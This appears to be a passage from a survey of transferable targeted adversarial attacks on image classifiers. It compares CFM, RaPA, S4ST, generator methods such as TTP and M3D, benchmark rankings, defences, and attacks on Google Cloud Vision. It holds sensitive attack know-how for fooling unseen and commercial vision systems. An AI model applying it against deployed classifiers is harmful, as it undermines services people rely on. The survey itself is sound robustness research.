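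The pruned networks must also stay accurate. As p rises, they differ more from each other but become less accurate, and attack success peaked at p = 5%. An earlier method, from *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2024), removes only redundant connections to protect accuracy. RaPA removes both important and unimportant connections, so its pruned networks vary more.

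### Output-layer attacks that work on features

CFM and RaPA are output-layer attacks by the definition used so far, because their loss is computed from the logits. Liang and colleagues make the same distinction and exclude attacks with an intermediate-layer loss from their experiments, saying that most are hard to adapt to a chosen target.

The division between output-layer and feature attacks is a poor guide to how the methods work. FDA avoids overfitting to the surrogate's last layers by leaving them out of the loss. CFM and RaPA keep those layers but feed them altered features at every step, so the perturbation can't rely on one exact route from the features to the label. If Inkawhich and colleagues are right that a network's later layers are more specific to that network, both approaches address the same problem.

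CFM's design is compatible with that view because it disturbs only the deeper layers, but Byun and colleagues had a more practical reason for this choice. Early features change so much when the picture is resized that mixing them would disrupt the attack. A direct test would be to disturb only the layers above the one FDA attacks, which should keep most of the gain if those layers cause most of the overfitting. S4ST gives a reason to doubt that they do, because it transfers very well without changing anything inside the surrogate. But rescaling the picture also changes the features at every layer, so it may have much the same effect as disturbing them directly.

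### Better ideas or more gradients?

Some of these methods cost far more than others:

| Method | Steps | Gradients per step | Total gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 299 | 1 | 299 |
| S4ST | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Everywhere Attack | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| RaPA | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |

Fine-tuning takes 170 steps plus the gradients for the covered copies. The variation adds little computing time. On an older graphics card, CFM took 3.72 seconds per image, compared with 3.29 for the same attack without mixing. On a newer card, S4ST added about 0.2 seconds to a 900-step attack.

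In their main tests, Su and colleagues computed 5,000 gradients per picture for every attack. Byun and colleagues had run several of the same attacks with about 300, using the same pictures, loss and perturbation budget. Comparing the two tests gives a rough idea of what the extra computation achieves. The table shows the average success of attacks computed on ResNet-50 against nine convolutional networks and five transformers. RDI is DI with the padded picture shrunk back to its original size, and ODI paints the picture onto a random 3D object.

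| Attack | Convolutional: 300 gradients | Convolutional: 5,000 | Transformers: 300 | Transformers: 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 30.9% | 35.2% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| RDI | 44.0% | 57.6% | 5.7% | 10.8% |
| ODI | 66.0% | 73.0% | 20.4% | 28.7% |
| CFM | 72.0% | 85.3% | 21.8% | 37.0% |
| RaPA | not tested | 88.0% | not tested | 50.7% |

More gradients helped every attack, but CFM with 300 gradients still did much better than RDI with 5,000, so most of CFM's advantage must come from the mixing. RaPA still beats CFM when both use the same amount of computation, though only by about 3 points on convolutional networks and 14 on transformers.

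RaPA gained more from extra computation than any other attack in the comparison. Its average success rose by 15.9 points when the attack went from 300 steps with one gradient each to 500 steps with five. The first version of the paper, *A Simple DropConnect Approach to Transfer-based Targeted Attack* (2025), had already reported this pattern. The pattern makes sense if any single pruned network is a poor guide for the attack and many must be averaged to get a good one.

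The Everywhere Attack's gain is harder to separate from the effect of its extra computation, because the fair baseline would be a logit attack that averages ten randomly resized copies per step. In *Everywhere Attack*'s tests from ResNet-50, CFM averaged 60.9% with one picture per step, while the logit attack reached 49.7% with ten. Adding the blocks to CFM raised its average to 69.8%, so they do seem to contribute something that feature mixing doesn't.

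Liu, Peng and colleagues compared S4ST with other image transformations, first using one gradient per step and then averaging the gradients of ten copies per step. With one gradient, S4ST reached 83.0% and the best of the other transformations reached 68.8%. With ten copies, S4ST rose to about 90% and the best of the others to about 82%, slightly below S4ST with a single copy. The attack without variation gained nothing from averaging, since ten identical copies all give the same gradient.

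These results don't show whether S4ST is better than RaPA, because the two papers' victims differ even when they have the same name. On the victim called ViT, ODI reached the target for 37.6% of pictures in Liu, Peng and colleagues' test but for only 15.5% in Su and colleagues' test, even though the second test used more than five times as many gradients.

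## How much does the attacker need to know about the victim's training data?

In the standard test, the surrogate is trained on the same images and labels as the victim. Someone attacking a company's private classifier would usually lack that data, so the success rates in the previous sections may be too high for such a victim. In their 2020 paper on multi-layer attacks, Inkawhich and colleagues checked this by changing the two networks' training data.

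### Different photographs, different labels

Restricted-ImageNet here consists of three smaller datasets built from ImageNet. Sets A and B each have 15 broad classes, most of which merge five ImageNet classes. Ten broad classes, including "bird" and "dog", appear in both sets but contain different ImageNet classes. A's birds are bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies, while B's are house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels. Set C has 20 broad classes.

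Inkawhich and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on each set. The networks correctly classified about 95% of test photographs from their own set. Those trained on A or B still correctly classified 81% to 88% of photographs from the shared classes of the other set, so most of what they had learned about birds also applied to species they had never seen.

The table shows targeted success rates for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with ten steps and a budget of 16/255. The last column shows the success rate if the victim picked labels at random. An attack can score below that rate because the victim still labels many of the altered pictures correctly.

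| Surrogate learned from | Victim learned from | Momentum | FDA, one layer | FDA, five layers | Five layers + cross-entropy | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 21.4% | 60.8% | 75.4% | 78.5% | 6.7% |
| A | B | 11.7% | 45.8% | 61.9% | 63.1% | 6.7% |
| All of ImageNet | B | 3.3% | 21.0% | 45.5% | 36.3% | 6.7% |
| A | All of ImageNet | 0.9% | 6.9% | 12.2% | 12.6% | 0.3–0.5% |

Without the shared photographs (the second row), the momentum attack lost 45% of its success and the full feature attack lost only 20%. With A and B exchanged, the losses were 41% and 28%. About 82% of the errors the feature attack caused on B still carried the target label, compared with 31% for the momentum attack and 7% for errors spread evenly over the 14 wrong labels.

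This result partly answers the reviewer's objection that FDA benefits from the victim's training data. The small classifiers learned only from A's photographs, and the attack still worked well against a victim trained on B. However, FDA used labelled photographs that the momentum attack didn't need, and both attacks had only ten steps and no diverse inputs. Although A and B share no photographs, some of their classes are similar. By ImageNet's class numbering, A's dogs include collies and malamutes, and B's include Border collies and Siberian huskies.

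All the attacks did much worse when the surrogate was trained on only 15 broad classes and the victim on all 1,000. Inkawhich and colleagues think this is because a network with an easier task learns coarser features. Their scoring was also strict, since an attack aimed at "dog" succeeded only if the victim predicted one of the five breeds in the surrogate's dog class, although ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds.

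When the surrogate was trained on C, the full attack's success rate rose from 12.6% to 23.9%, which the paper attributes to C's larger number of classes. But the classes within each of C's groups are also more alike. Its dogs are five kinds of retriever, so a picture that looks vaguely like a retriever has a good chance of receiving a label that counts as a success.

### When the surrogate's labels are too fine

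The third row contains the exception mentioned earlier, in which adding cross-entropy made the five-layer attack less successful. The error rate also fell, from 59.2% to 48.8%, so the share of errors that hit the target hardly changed (77% and 74%). The extra term left more pictures with their original label rather than sending them to the wrong class.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows how this could happen. To turn a fish into a "bird" for the 15-class victim, the attacker picks one of the original bird classes at random, perhaps "robin", and aims for it on the 1,000-class surrogate. Suppose that two of the surrogate's logits are

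z_robin = b + r and z_chickadee = b + c,

where b is evidence for any kind of bird, and r and c are evidence for one species. After a few steps, the surrogate might give "robin" 60%, "chickadee" 39% and everything else 1%. Cross-entropy then raises the robin's logit with a strength of 0.40 and lowers the chickadee's with a strength of 0.39. Since b is part of both logits, its net push is only 0.01, while r gets the full 0.40. The attack now works mainly on the difference between robins and chickadees. The victim calls both of them "bird" and needs more of b.

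FDA's small classifier for "robin" should suffer less from this problem. It learned to distinguish photographs of robins from those of all the other classes, most of which show no bird, so b remains good evidence. If this account is right, an output-layer attack should also suffer less with the logit loss than with cross-entropy, because the logit loss gives b and r the same weight. Inkawhich and colleagues ran their tests before anyone had proposed the logit loss for transfer attacks.

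### A generator for each target class

Other researchers have used more data to improve transfer. In 2021, Naseer and colleagues proposed transferable targeted perturbations (TTP), which trains a second network, the generator, to alter pictures while the surrogate's weights stay fixed. Once trained, the generator turns any photograph into an attack on its one target class in a single pass, without computing gradients.

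TTP compares the altered pictures with real photographs of the target class. Let P be the surrogate's probabilities for an altered picture and Q its probabilities for a photograph of a fire truck. The main loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions:

L = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P).

An ordinary cross-entropy loss pushes the probability of "fire truck" toward 100%. If real fire trucks typically get 85%, with 10% for "tow truck", TTP pushes the output toward those probabilities instead. Training compares each altered picture with a randomly chosen photograph of a fire truck, so the generator can't succeed by copying a single photograph.

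The full objective adds two more losses:

L_total = L + L_aug + L_sim.

L_aug is the same comparison for source pictures that the attacker has randomly rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured before the generator alters them. L_sim compares similarities within a batch. It trains the generator to make the outputs for the altered pictures and the altered copies resemble each other about as much as the outputs for real fire trucks do.

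When the surrogate was trained with labels, TTP computes all these losses from the 1,000 class scores, so it is an output-layer attack, although it needs photographs of the target class. TTP can also use the features of a network trained without labels, which makes it a feature attack. This version still transferred better than two older generator methods that used a surrogate trained with labels.

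Training a generator for one target class takes 20 passes over 50,000 source photographs and about 1,300 photographs of the target. Including the varied copies, the generator processes about two million pictures. A 300-step logit attack would need as many gradients to attack about 6,700 pictures, so training a generator is worthwhile only for an attacker with at least that many pictures and one target. Covering all of ImageNet would take 1,000 generators for each surrogate, which *Everywhere Attack* describes as prohibitive.

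A generator that takes the target class as a second input can serve several classes, but its success rate usually falls. In Chen, Sun and colleagues' *Dual-Flow* (2025), an earlier generator of this kind averaged 70.0% success in attacks transferred from Inception v3 when trained for one target at a time, and 52.8% when it served several. The paper's own method, which adapts a pretrained image-generating model, had a much smaller drop, from 76.8% to 74.0%.

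### TTP against the logit attack

Naseer and colleagues reported much higher rates than FDA's on ten target classes. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, TTP reached 84.4% and the multi-layer FDA 48.3%. Later in 2021, Zhao, Liu and Larson compared TTP with their logit attack on the same ten targets, using either ResNet-50 or four ResNets together as the surrogate:

| Surrogate | Victim | Logit attack | TTP |
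|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 72.5% | 78.6% |
| Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 99.4% | 92.9% |
| Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 97.7% | 89.6% |
| Average | | 86.4% | 85.2% |

The averages are almost equal, but TTP did better with one surrogate and the logit attack did better with four. This may be because the logit attack can fit each picture separately, while a single generator has to produce perturbations for all the pictures that work on four networks.

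The near tie also depends on a good surrogate. From VGG19, TTP succeeded against DenseNet-121 on 45.8% of pictures, while the logit attack succeeded on 13.2% from the similar VGG-16 in the test described earlier. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Chen and colleagues found that TTP averaged 31.1% over six victims and the logit attack 3.2%. Their logit baseline may be too weak, since it reached only 12.7% from ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121. Still, generators seem to transfer much better than the logit attack from a poor surrogate, perhaps because they have to find changes that work on thousands of pictures.

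However, they may be easier for people to spot. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares perturbations with the target class "hippopotamus" and describes TTP's as more suspicious-looking than those of step-by-step attacks, which look like noise.

### Training against two surrogates that disagree

A generator can still overfit to a fixed surrogate. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, start from a bound on how often an attack fails:

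failure on the victim ≤ failure on the surrogate + largest disagreement + a small term.

The disagreement is between any two accurate classifiers on the altered pictures. Most attacks reduce only the failure on the surrogate. The bound suggests a way of training, but it guarantees little by itself, because two classifiers that agree on every ordinary photograph could still disagree on every altered one.

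Their method, M3D, uses two surrogates with the same architecture, D₁ and D₂, and keeps training both of them. For an altered picture x′, their disagreement is the sum of the absolute differences between their outputs:

L_d = ‖D₁(x′) − D₂(x′)‖₁.

The generator minimises L_d plus the cross-entropy for the target class on both surrogates. The surrogates are then updated to increase L_d while staying accurate on ordinary labelled photographs. If D₁ classifies an altered goose as a fire truck and D₂ doesn't, the generator has to change the picture until both do, and the surrogates' next update pushes them to disagree in a new way.

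M3D needs 49,950 labelled training photographs for each generator, about as many as TTP's source pictures, and the labels as well. Updating two full classifiers at each step adds to the cost. These are the targeted success rates on ten target classes with pictures from all the other classes:

| Surrogate | Victim | TTP | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 81.6% | 94.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 94.2% |
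| VGG19 | ResNet-152 | 27.2% | 68.4% |

TTP and M3D caused errors about equally often, so M3D's advantage is in making the victim predict the target class. Most of that advantage comes from the disagreement term. With ResNet-50 surrogates and VGG19 as the victim, targeted success was 71.3% for a generator trained on one fixed surrogate, 76.9% with two trainable surrogates but no disagreement term, and 92.4% with the full method.

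The version with one fixed surrogate reached 81.7% on DenseNet-121, the same as TTP, although it used cross-entropy and never compared its images with real examples of the target class. TTP's distribution matching may therefore matter less than the generator and the amount of training.

### Retraining the surrogate once

An attacker can also use the data to train a better surrogate, which can be used for every target class. Springer and colleagues used adversarially trained ResNet-50s and measured the size of the changes each had learned to resist as a straight-line length. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, moves each value by only about a fifteenth of a level on the 255-level scale.

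The test used 1,000 photographs, 300 steps and the usual perturbation budget of 16/255. Two of the victim models, ViT and CLIP, are transformers. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures instead of ImageNet's labeled ones.

| Surrogate resists changes of length | Loss | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | Cross-entropy | 9.6% | 10.6% | 40.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
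| 0 (ordinary) | Logit | 40.0% | 43.6% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 59.4% | 50.8% | 78.8% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | Logit | 78.8% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 69.3% | 58.2% | 69.9% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| 1 | Logit | 62.4% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Cross-entropy on the slightly robust surrogate did better than the logit loss on the ordinary one against every victim in the table. On the most robust surrogate, cross-entropy beat the logit loss against the three convolutional networks. The choice of loss mattered a lot in the earlier sections, but which loss works better evidently depends on the surrogate. The rates for the ordinary surrogate differ from those of Zhao, Liu and Larson, who reached only 9.4% on Inception v3, so comparisons are safest within the table.

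Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to features that networks share. A slightly robust network no longer relies on the most fragile patterns, and the features it uses overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. A very robust network ignores many of the fragile patterns that ordinary victims depend on, so an attack computed on it leaves those patterns unchanged. The best amount of robustness was about 0.1 for convolutional victims and higher for transformers. The CLIP result is the most relevant to an attacker without the victim's data, because the success rate rose from 0.4% to 26.7% even though CLIP learned a different task.

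In a related approach, Wu, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement*, argue that attacks overfit when the surrogate itself generalises poorly. Their method, SASD-WS, retrains the surrogate with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights w whose loss stays low when they change a little:

min over w, max over e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ: L(w + e).

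Here e is a change to the weights, whereas adversarial training changes the picture. The method combines this with distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, and then scales the weights to approximate an average over many pruned copies. This is exact for a single linear layer, where randomly removing 5% of the weights gives, on average, the same output as multiplying them all by 0.95. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, SASD-WS scored highest among the attacks in its group.

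### Whose data is it?

In the standard tests, FDA's classifiers, the generators, the retrained surrogates and the victims were all trained on ImageNet. Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) call this data leakage in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, where they mainly criticize generators said to work across datasets. TTP, for example, transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 about as well with paintings as source images (84.8%) as with photographs (81.6%), so the attacker evidently doesn't need the victim's photographs as starting points. But the surrogate that guided the generator was trained on the victim's training set, which also supplied the examples of the target class.

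Attacks that need no extra data avoid only part of this problem. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024), an early version of the S4ST paper, reports beating attacks that need extra data by a large margin, using only a surrogate model and the image being attacked. However, the surrogate was still trained on the victim's training photographs and labels.

Gonçalves and colleagues propose a generator, CD-MTA, that takes two pictures, the one to alter and a single example of the target class. Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), in *AIM*, had also guided a generator with an example picture, but their loss still used the surrogate's class scores. CD-MTA's loss uses only features:

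L = 10 · [1 − cos(f_ℓ(x′), f_ℓ(x_t))] + [1 − cos(E(x′), E(x_t))].

Here x′ is the altered picture, x_t is the example, f_ℓ is a middle layer of the surrogate, and E is the generator's first stage. Because the loss contains no labels, the attacker can choose a new target after training by supplying a new example.

The generator was trained on 200 ImageNet classes and then targeted the other 800. It reached the target class on 44.1% of images when transferring from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, and on 34.6% in the other direction. The best earlier generator reached 23.1% and 23.8%, and chance is 0.1%. Gonçalves and colleagues also tried different layers of ResNet-50. The 14 by 14 feature maps worked best, while the last feature maps and the logits did worse. FDA had also worked best at that depth, so this result is separate evidence for attacking the middle of the network, at least when the generator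 has never seen the target class.

CD-MTA copies the features of a single photograph, as the Activation Attack did in 2019 with a success rate of under 3%. Gonçalves and colleagues attribute CD-MTA's results to how its generator passes on the photograph's features position by position, so that the perturbation lines up with the photograph. But the Activation Attack also compared features position by position. Training on many pairs of pictures may be the more important difference, since it favours perturbations that work in general.

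The 800 classes were new to the generator but not to the surrogate, which had learned all 1,000, so tests on other datasets are stricter. CD-MTA reached 5.9% to 12.8% against classifiers of 200 bird species, where random labels would give 0.5%, and it also worked to some extent on aircraft and cars. It had little or no success on CIFAR-10 (9.0% to 13.1%) and STL-10 (5.8% to 6.7%), which each have ten broad classes, so random labels would give 10%.

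## How do the attacks rank in one common test, and how do they fare against other kinds of victim?

Most of the success rates so far come from papers that each chose their own pictures, victims and number of steps. Wang and colleagues released a benchmark in February 2026 that tests many of the attacks under the same conditions. It uses the 1,000 pictures and target labels from the 2017 contest, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, with a budget of 16 levels, 300 steps and, for most attacks, a ResNet-50 surrogate. The victims are three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception v3), four vision transformers and five defended classifiers.

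Wang and colleagues rank the attacks by their average success rate over all 13 networks, including the surrogate. Including the surrogate can put attacks in the wrong order. Self-universality (SU), which attacks the whole picture and a random crop together, averages 10.8%, and IDAA averages 8.7%. But most of SU's average comes from its perfect score on the surrogate. On the three unseen convolutional networks, SU reaches the target on only 5% of pictures, against 17% for IDAA.

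The averages below therefore leave out the surrogate and the defended networks:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Three unseen convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to Transform (L2T) | 100.0% | 82.8% | 73.7% |
| Everywhere Attack | 99.8% | 60.5% | 49.1% |
| Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) | 99.1% | 54.7% | 42.4% |
| ODI | 98.8% | 24.7% | 19.8% |
| OPS | 84.4% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
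| Logit calibration | 56.5% | 20.0% | 10.2% |
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | 97.3% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Poincaré distance and triplet loss | 100.0% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| SU | 100.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% |

L2T, which learns a new combination of image changes at every step, is far ahead, although Wang and colleagues call the Everywhere Attack the state of the art in their commentary. On the unseen convolutional networks, the five image transformations borrowed from untargeted work average 33% and the four designed for targeted attacks average 27%, but they write that the targeted designs generally do better. The borrowed average depends heavily on L2T and the targeted average on the Everywhere Attack. Without these two attacks, the borrowed methods still lead, 21% to 16%.

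### Do attacks on intermediate layers win?

Wang and colleagues also report that attacks on intermediate representations consistently beat attacks on the final logits. They count CFM, feature-space fine-tuning and the Poincaré loss among the former, and the logit loss and logit calibration among the latter.

Their own figures don't support this. Only CFM beats the logit attack. On the unseen convolutional networks, fine-tuning succeeds about half as often as the logit attack, and the Poincaré loss about a third as often.

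The grouping is also doubtful. The Poincaré loss measures how far the surrogate's logits are from a point representing the target class, and CFM mixes intermediate features but minimises the logit loss. Of the three, only fine-tuning computes a loss from intermediate features, and only in its last few steps. The comparison does support the claim that disturbing the surrogate's features helps an attack whose loss is computed on the output.

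The figures don't refute the case for feature attacks either. The result of fine-tuning depends on the starting image, and the benchmark doesn't compare it with the same attack before fine-tuning. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* made that comparison and found gains. The targeted tables also leave out FDA, the feature attack with the best targeted record. Two other feature-based methods did very badly (0.7% and 3.8%), but they were designed for untargeted attacks.

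Untargeted tests have covered feature attacks more thoroughly, and they disagree. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, a study published in 2025, compared 23 attacks. Among the feature attacks, a middle layer always worked best and the last convolutional layers did much worse. One of the best, the feature importance-aware attack (FIA), suppresses the middle-layer features that matter most to the original class. The table gives the error rates it caused from ResNet-50, next to those for diverse inputs (DI), in both studies:

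| Study | Victim | DI | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* | Inception v3 | 69.8% | 88.4% |
| *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* | ViT | 36.9% | 61.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Inception v3 | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT | 27.5% | 12.6% |

The two studies rank the attacks in opposite orders, even though they use the same surrogate architecture and budget. One difference is that Wang and colleagues stop untargeted attacks after ten steps, while the other study runs each attack until it levels off. The two may also have used different trained weights. A single benchmark isn't enough to determine which kind of attack is better.

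### Why does the logit attack score so much lower than in 2021?

In 2021, the logit attack of Zhao, Liu and Larson, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, made VGG-16 predict the target class on 62.7% of pictures and Inception v3 on 9.4%. In the 2026 benchmark, with the same budget and number of steps, its success rate fell to 22.8% on VGG-16 and rose to 19.4% on Inception v3. On the surrogate itself, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to 57.2%.

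Leaving out the varied inputs would not produce this pattern, because an attack without them does very well on its surrogate but almost never transfers. Something seems to have made the surrogate harder to attack.

New weights are an obvious possible explanation. Wang and colleagues note that Torchvision's updated ResNets were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend using them. If they followed this advice, the "ResNet-50" of 2026 is a different surrogate from the one of 2021. A more robust surrogate can also raise attack success against one victim and lower it against another, as it did in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, though the loss on VGG-16 there was far smaller.

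Other attacks also scored lower, as expected from a change of surrogate. ODI averaged 66.0% over nine convolutional networks in Byun and colleagues' test, which used about 300 gradients, but 24.7% over three here. The victims differ, but probably not by enough to explain the whole drop.

The updated weights are only a plausible part of the explanation. They can't simply make a logit loss ineffective, because CFM also uses that loss and reached the target on 99.1% of pictures on the same surrogate. The way the benchmark's code resizes pictures, or some other setting, may also be involved, and the pictures were larger in 2021, at 299 by 299 pixels. Running the same code with the old weights and then the new ones would separate these causes, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

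### Were the surrogates the same?

Generators need a separate check because the benchmark's table for them doesn't name the surrogate. On the three convolutional networks other than ResNet-50, TTP averages 52.3% and M3D 76.0%, which would put M3D second only to L2T. The benchmark's default surrogate is ResNet-50, but both generators reached the target slightly more often on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, which would be odd if they had trained against ResNet-50. If the surrogate was a different network, some of the victims treated as unseen could be closely related to it.

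The generators may also have faced fewer target classes. Liu, Peng and colleagues put the training time for one M3D generator at about ten hours, so covering all 1,000 classes would take some 10,000 hours. In their own comparison they used ten target classes and a ResNet-50 surrogate for every attack. These are the average targeted success rates:

| Attack | Extra pictures for training | Five convolutional networks | Five transformers |
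|---|---|---|---|
| S4ST | None | 93.3% | 77.7% |
| SASD-WS | 1.2 million | 90.1% | 61.2% |
| CFM | None | 87.6% | 63.2% |
| M3D | 50,000 | 80.7% | 58.7% |
| ODI | None | 71.3% | 44.3% |
| TTP | 50,000 | 53.6% | 26.0% |

CFM is ahead of M3D in this test but 21 points behind it on convolutional networks in the benchmark. The step-by-step attacks ran for 900 steps here, three times as many as in the benchmark, and the designers of S4ST made the comparison. This test is still the safer basis for judging generators, because every attack uses the same source architecture.

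The benchmark's table for ensembles has a similar problem. The plain ensemble attack reached the target on about 99% of pictures on ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and Inception v3, so all three were presumably among its surrogates. It averaged 0.6% on the transformers, the only victims that were clearly not surrogates. SASD-WS has the highest overall average in its group, but on the transformers it reached 38.0%, slightly less than the 40.7% of MBA, which samples many variants of a surrogate's weights.

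### Copies, steps and saved files

Unequal computation has distorted many earlier rankings. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* judges only about half of the published comparisons it examined to be fair. Some attacks averaged the gradients of several altered copies of the image at each step, while the older attacks they were reported to beat used only one copy.

With equal numbers of copies per step, DI, from 2018, beat several later methods: variance tuning, translation, rescaling pixel values and mixing in other pictures. In an untargeted test from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, DI caused errors on 76.5% of pictures with 20 copies per step, compared with 68.6% for variance tuning. With only one copy, DI still reached 65.4%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to how much each method changes the surrogate's leading logit. DI changed it more than a hundred times as much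 as translation, which ranked second on that measure.

They tested this only for untargeted attacks, but the targeted results of Liu, Peng and colleagues are consistent with it. DI averaged 22.4% over 14 victims, compared with 4.4% for rescaled pixel values and 2.1% for mixed-in pictures, even though those two took over four times as long per picture. The finding doesn't extend to the newest methods, since S4ST did far better than DI in the same test, in about the same time.

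Giving every attack the same number of steps isn't always fair. In the re-evaluation, untargeted attacks with momentum peaked within ten steps and sometimes got worse afterwards, while other kinds of attack were still improving. Plotting success against steps would show whether an attack had stopped too early or run too long.

Another problem is that many researchers test exact decimal values and never save the finished picture to an image file, which stores whole numbers. With steps of 1.6 levels, a value of 100 might end at 114.4, which would be saved as 114. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, so it probably matters little with a budget of 16. JPEG compression changes pictures more. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the pictures before the test, but give no figure for the effect.

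They also ask researchers to report how much computation an attack needs, though their own tables list neither gradient counts nor running time. This matters for their ranking because the Everywhere Attack, at its published setting, needs ten times as many gradients per step as the logit attack. In their 2023 benchmark of more than 30 attacks, Li and colleagues had already complained of unfair comparisons.

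### Vision transformers

Changing the victim from a convolutional network to a transformer lowers targeted success for most attacks, but the size of the drop depends on the transformer. These are the benchmark's results from ResNet-50:

| Attack | ViT | PiT | Swin | Visformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 41.5% | 75.3% | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| Everywhere Attack | 23.0% | 46.0% | 54.7% | 72.6% |
| CFM | 21.6% | 38.1% | 46.0% | 63.7% |
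| Logit loss | 2.4% | 5.5% | 10.5% | 24.7% |

Among the transformers, every attack in the table did best on Visformer and worst on ViT. Visformer combines attention with convolutional layers, so it has more in common with ResNet-50 than ViT does. The logit attack reached the target more often on Visformer than on VGG-16. An average over transformers therefore depends as much on which ones the researchers picked as on the attack.

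Varying the picture strongly enough leaves a modest gap. S4ST reached 63.0% on ViT and 86.3% on Swin in Liu, Peng and colleagues' main test.

A transformer can also serve as the surrogate, although Weng and colleagues' attacks had hardly ever transferred from one transformer to another. With ViT as the surrogate, S4ST averaged 81.6% on other transformers and 50.3% on convolutional networks. With a version of VGG-16 as the surrogate, it reached 76.8% on convolutional networks, whereas the logit attack had never exceeded about 13% from VGG-16 in 2021. These surrogates evidently looked poor partly because earlier attacks had overfitted to them.

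### Defended networks

Almost every targeted attack in the benchmark fails against four of the five defences:

- On the adversarially trained network, no attack except OPS reached the target on more than 0.3% of pictures.
- On the network with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies, the highest rate apart from OPS was 0.4%.
- Against DiffPure, which cleans pictures with an image-generating diffusion model, it was 2.9%.
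- Against NRP, another cleaning network, one ensemble attack reached 18.1%, but apart from OPS no other got beyond 3.5%.

The fifth defence, HGD, is a network that removes adversarial noise, and it hardly protects the classifier. L2T reached the target on 86.8% of pictures with HGD in place, slightly more than its average on undefended convolutional networks. CFM reached 54.2% and the logit attack 32.6%. HGD also did little in another benchmark, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, where untargeted DI still caused errors on 98.9% of pictures. According to the same study, a defence can become too closely fitted to the kind of attack used in its design.

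The OPS row is harder to believe. Its targeted success rates are 45.2% on the adversarially trained network, 36.3% with randomised smoothing, 48.8% with NRP and 39.1% with DiffPure, but only 19.7% on undefended VGG-16. It would be strange for an attack to succeed more than twice as often on a network trained to resist adversarial images as on an undefended one.

Those figures look more like error rates. Most untargeted attacks in the benchmark make the adversarially trained network misclassify 40% to 50% of pictures, and 45.2% falls in that range. A mix-up of the two measures seems the more likely explanation, though OPS may be a real exception, since it was also the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark. The row needs to be rerun before anyone relies on it.

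Adversarial training does not always keep targeted success near zero, because its strength varies. Liu, Peng and colleagues tested S4ST on several networks trained to resist changes of different sizes. S4ST reached the target on 89.2% of pictures against the network with the weakest training, and on 2.2% against the network that was hardest to attack. Even that network misclassified 31.0% of the altered pictures whose originals it had classified correctly, so a defence that blocks the chosen label may still allow many other errors.

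The surrogate matters here too, and the better choice depends on whether the attacker expects a defended victim. The DRA attack first retrains its surrogate on 1.2 million labelled pictures. In the ten-target comparison, it reached the target on 73.4% and 71.8% of pictures against two adversarially trained networks, compared with 18.1% and 28.3% for S4ST. Against undefended convolutional networks, DRA averaged 63.2%, 30 points below S4ST.

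### Commercial services

A commercial image-recognition service has unknown training data, an unknown architecture and its own set of labels. It usually returns several labels per picture, so researchers count an attack as successful if the target, or a label close to it in meaning, appears anywhere among them. This is more lenient than the ImageNet rule, where the target must be the top label.

Even so, early success rates were low. In 2021 Zhao, Liu and Larson attacked four surrogates together and tested 100 pictures on Google Cloud Vision. The logit attack produced the target label on 18% of them, the Poincaré loss on 8% and cross-entropy on 7%. The logit and cross-entropy attacks each removed the correct label on 51%, so the logit loss did better than cross-entropy only at reaching the target.

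Later papers report higher success rates on the same Google service. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* reached 50% with four surrogates, compared with 27% for the same attack without pruning. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* succeeded on 342 of 500 pictures (68%) with a ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, while its baseline succeeded on 232 (46%). *Everywhere Attack* still describes Google's service as much harder to attack than the usual research networks.

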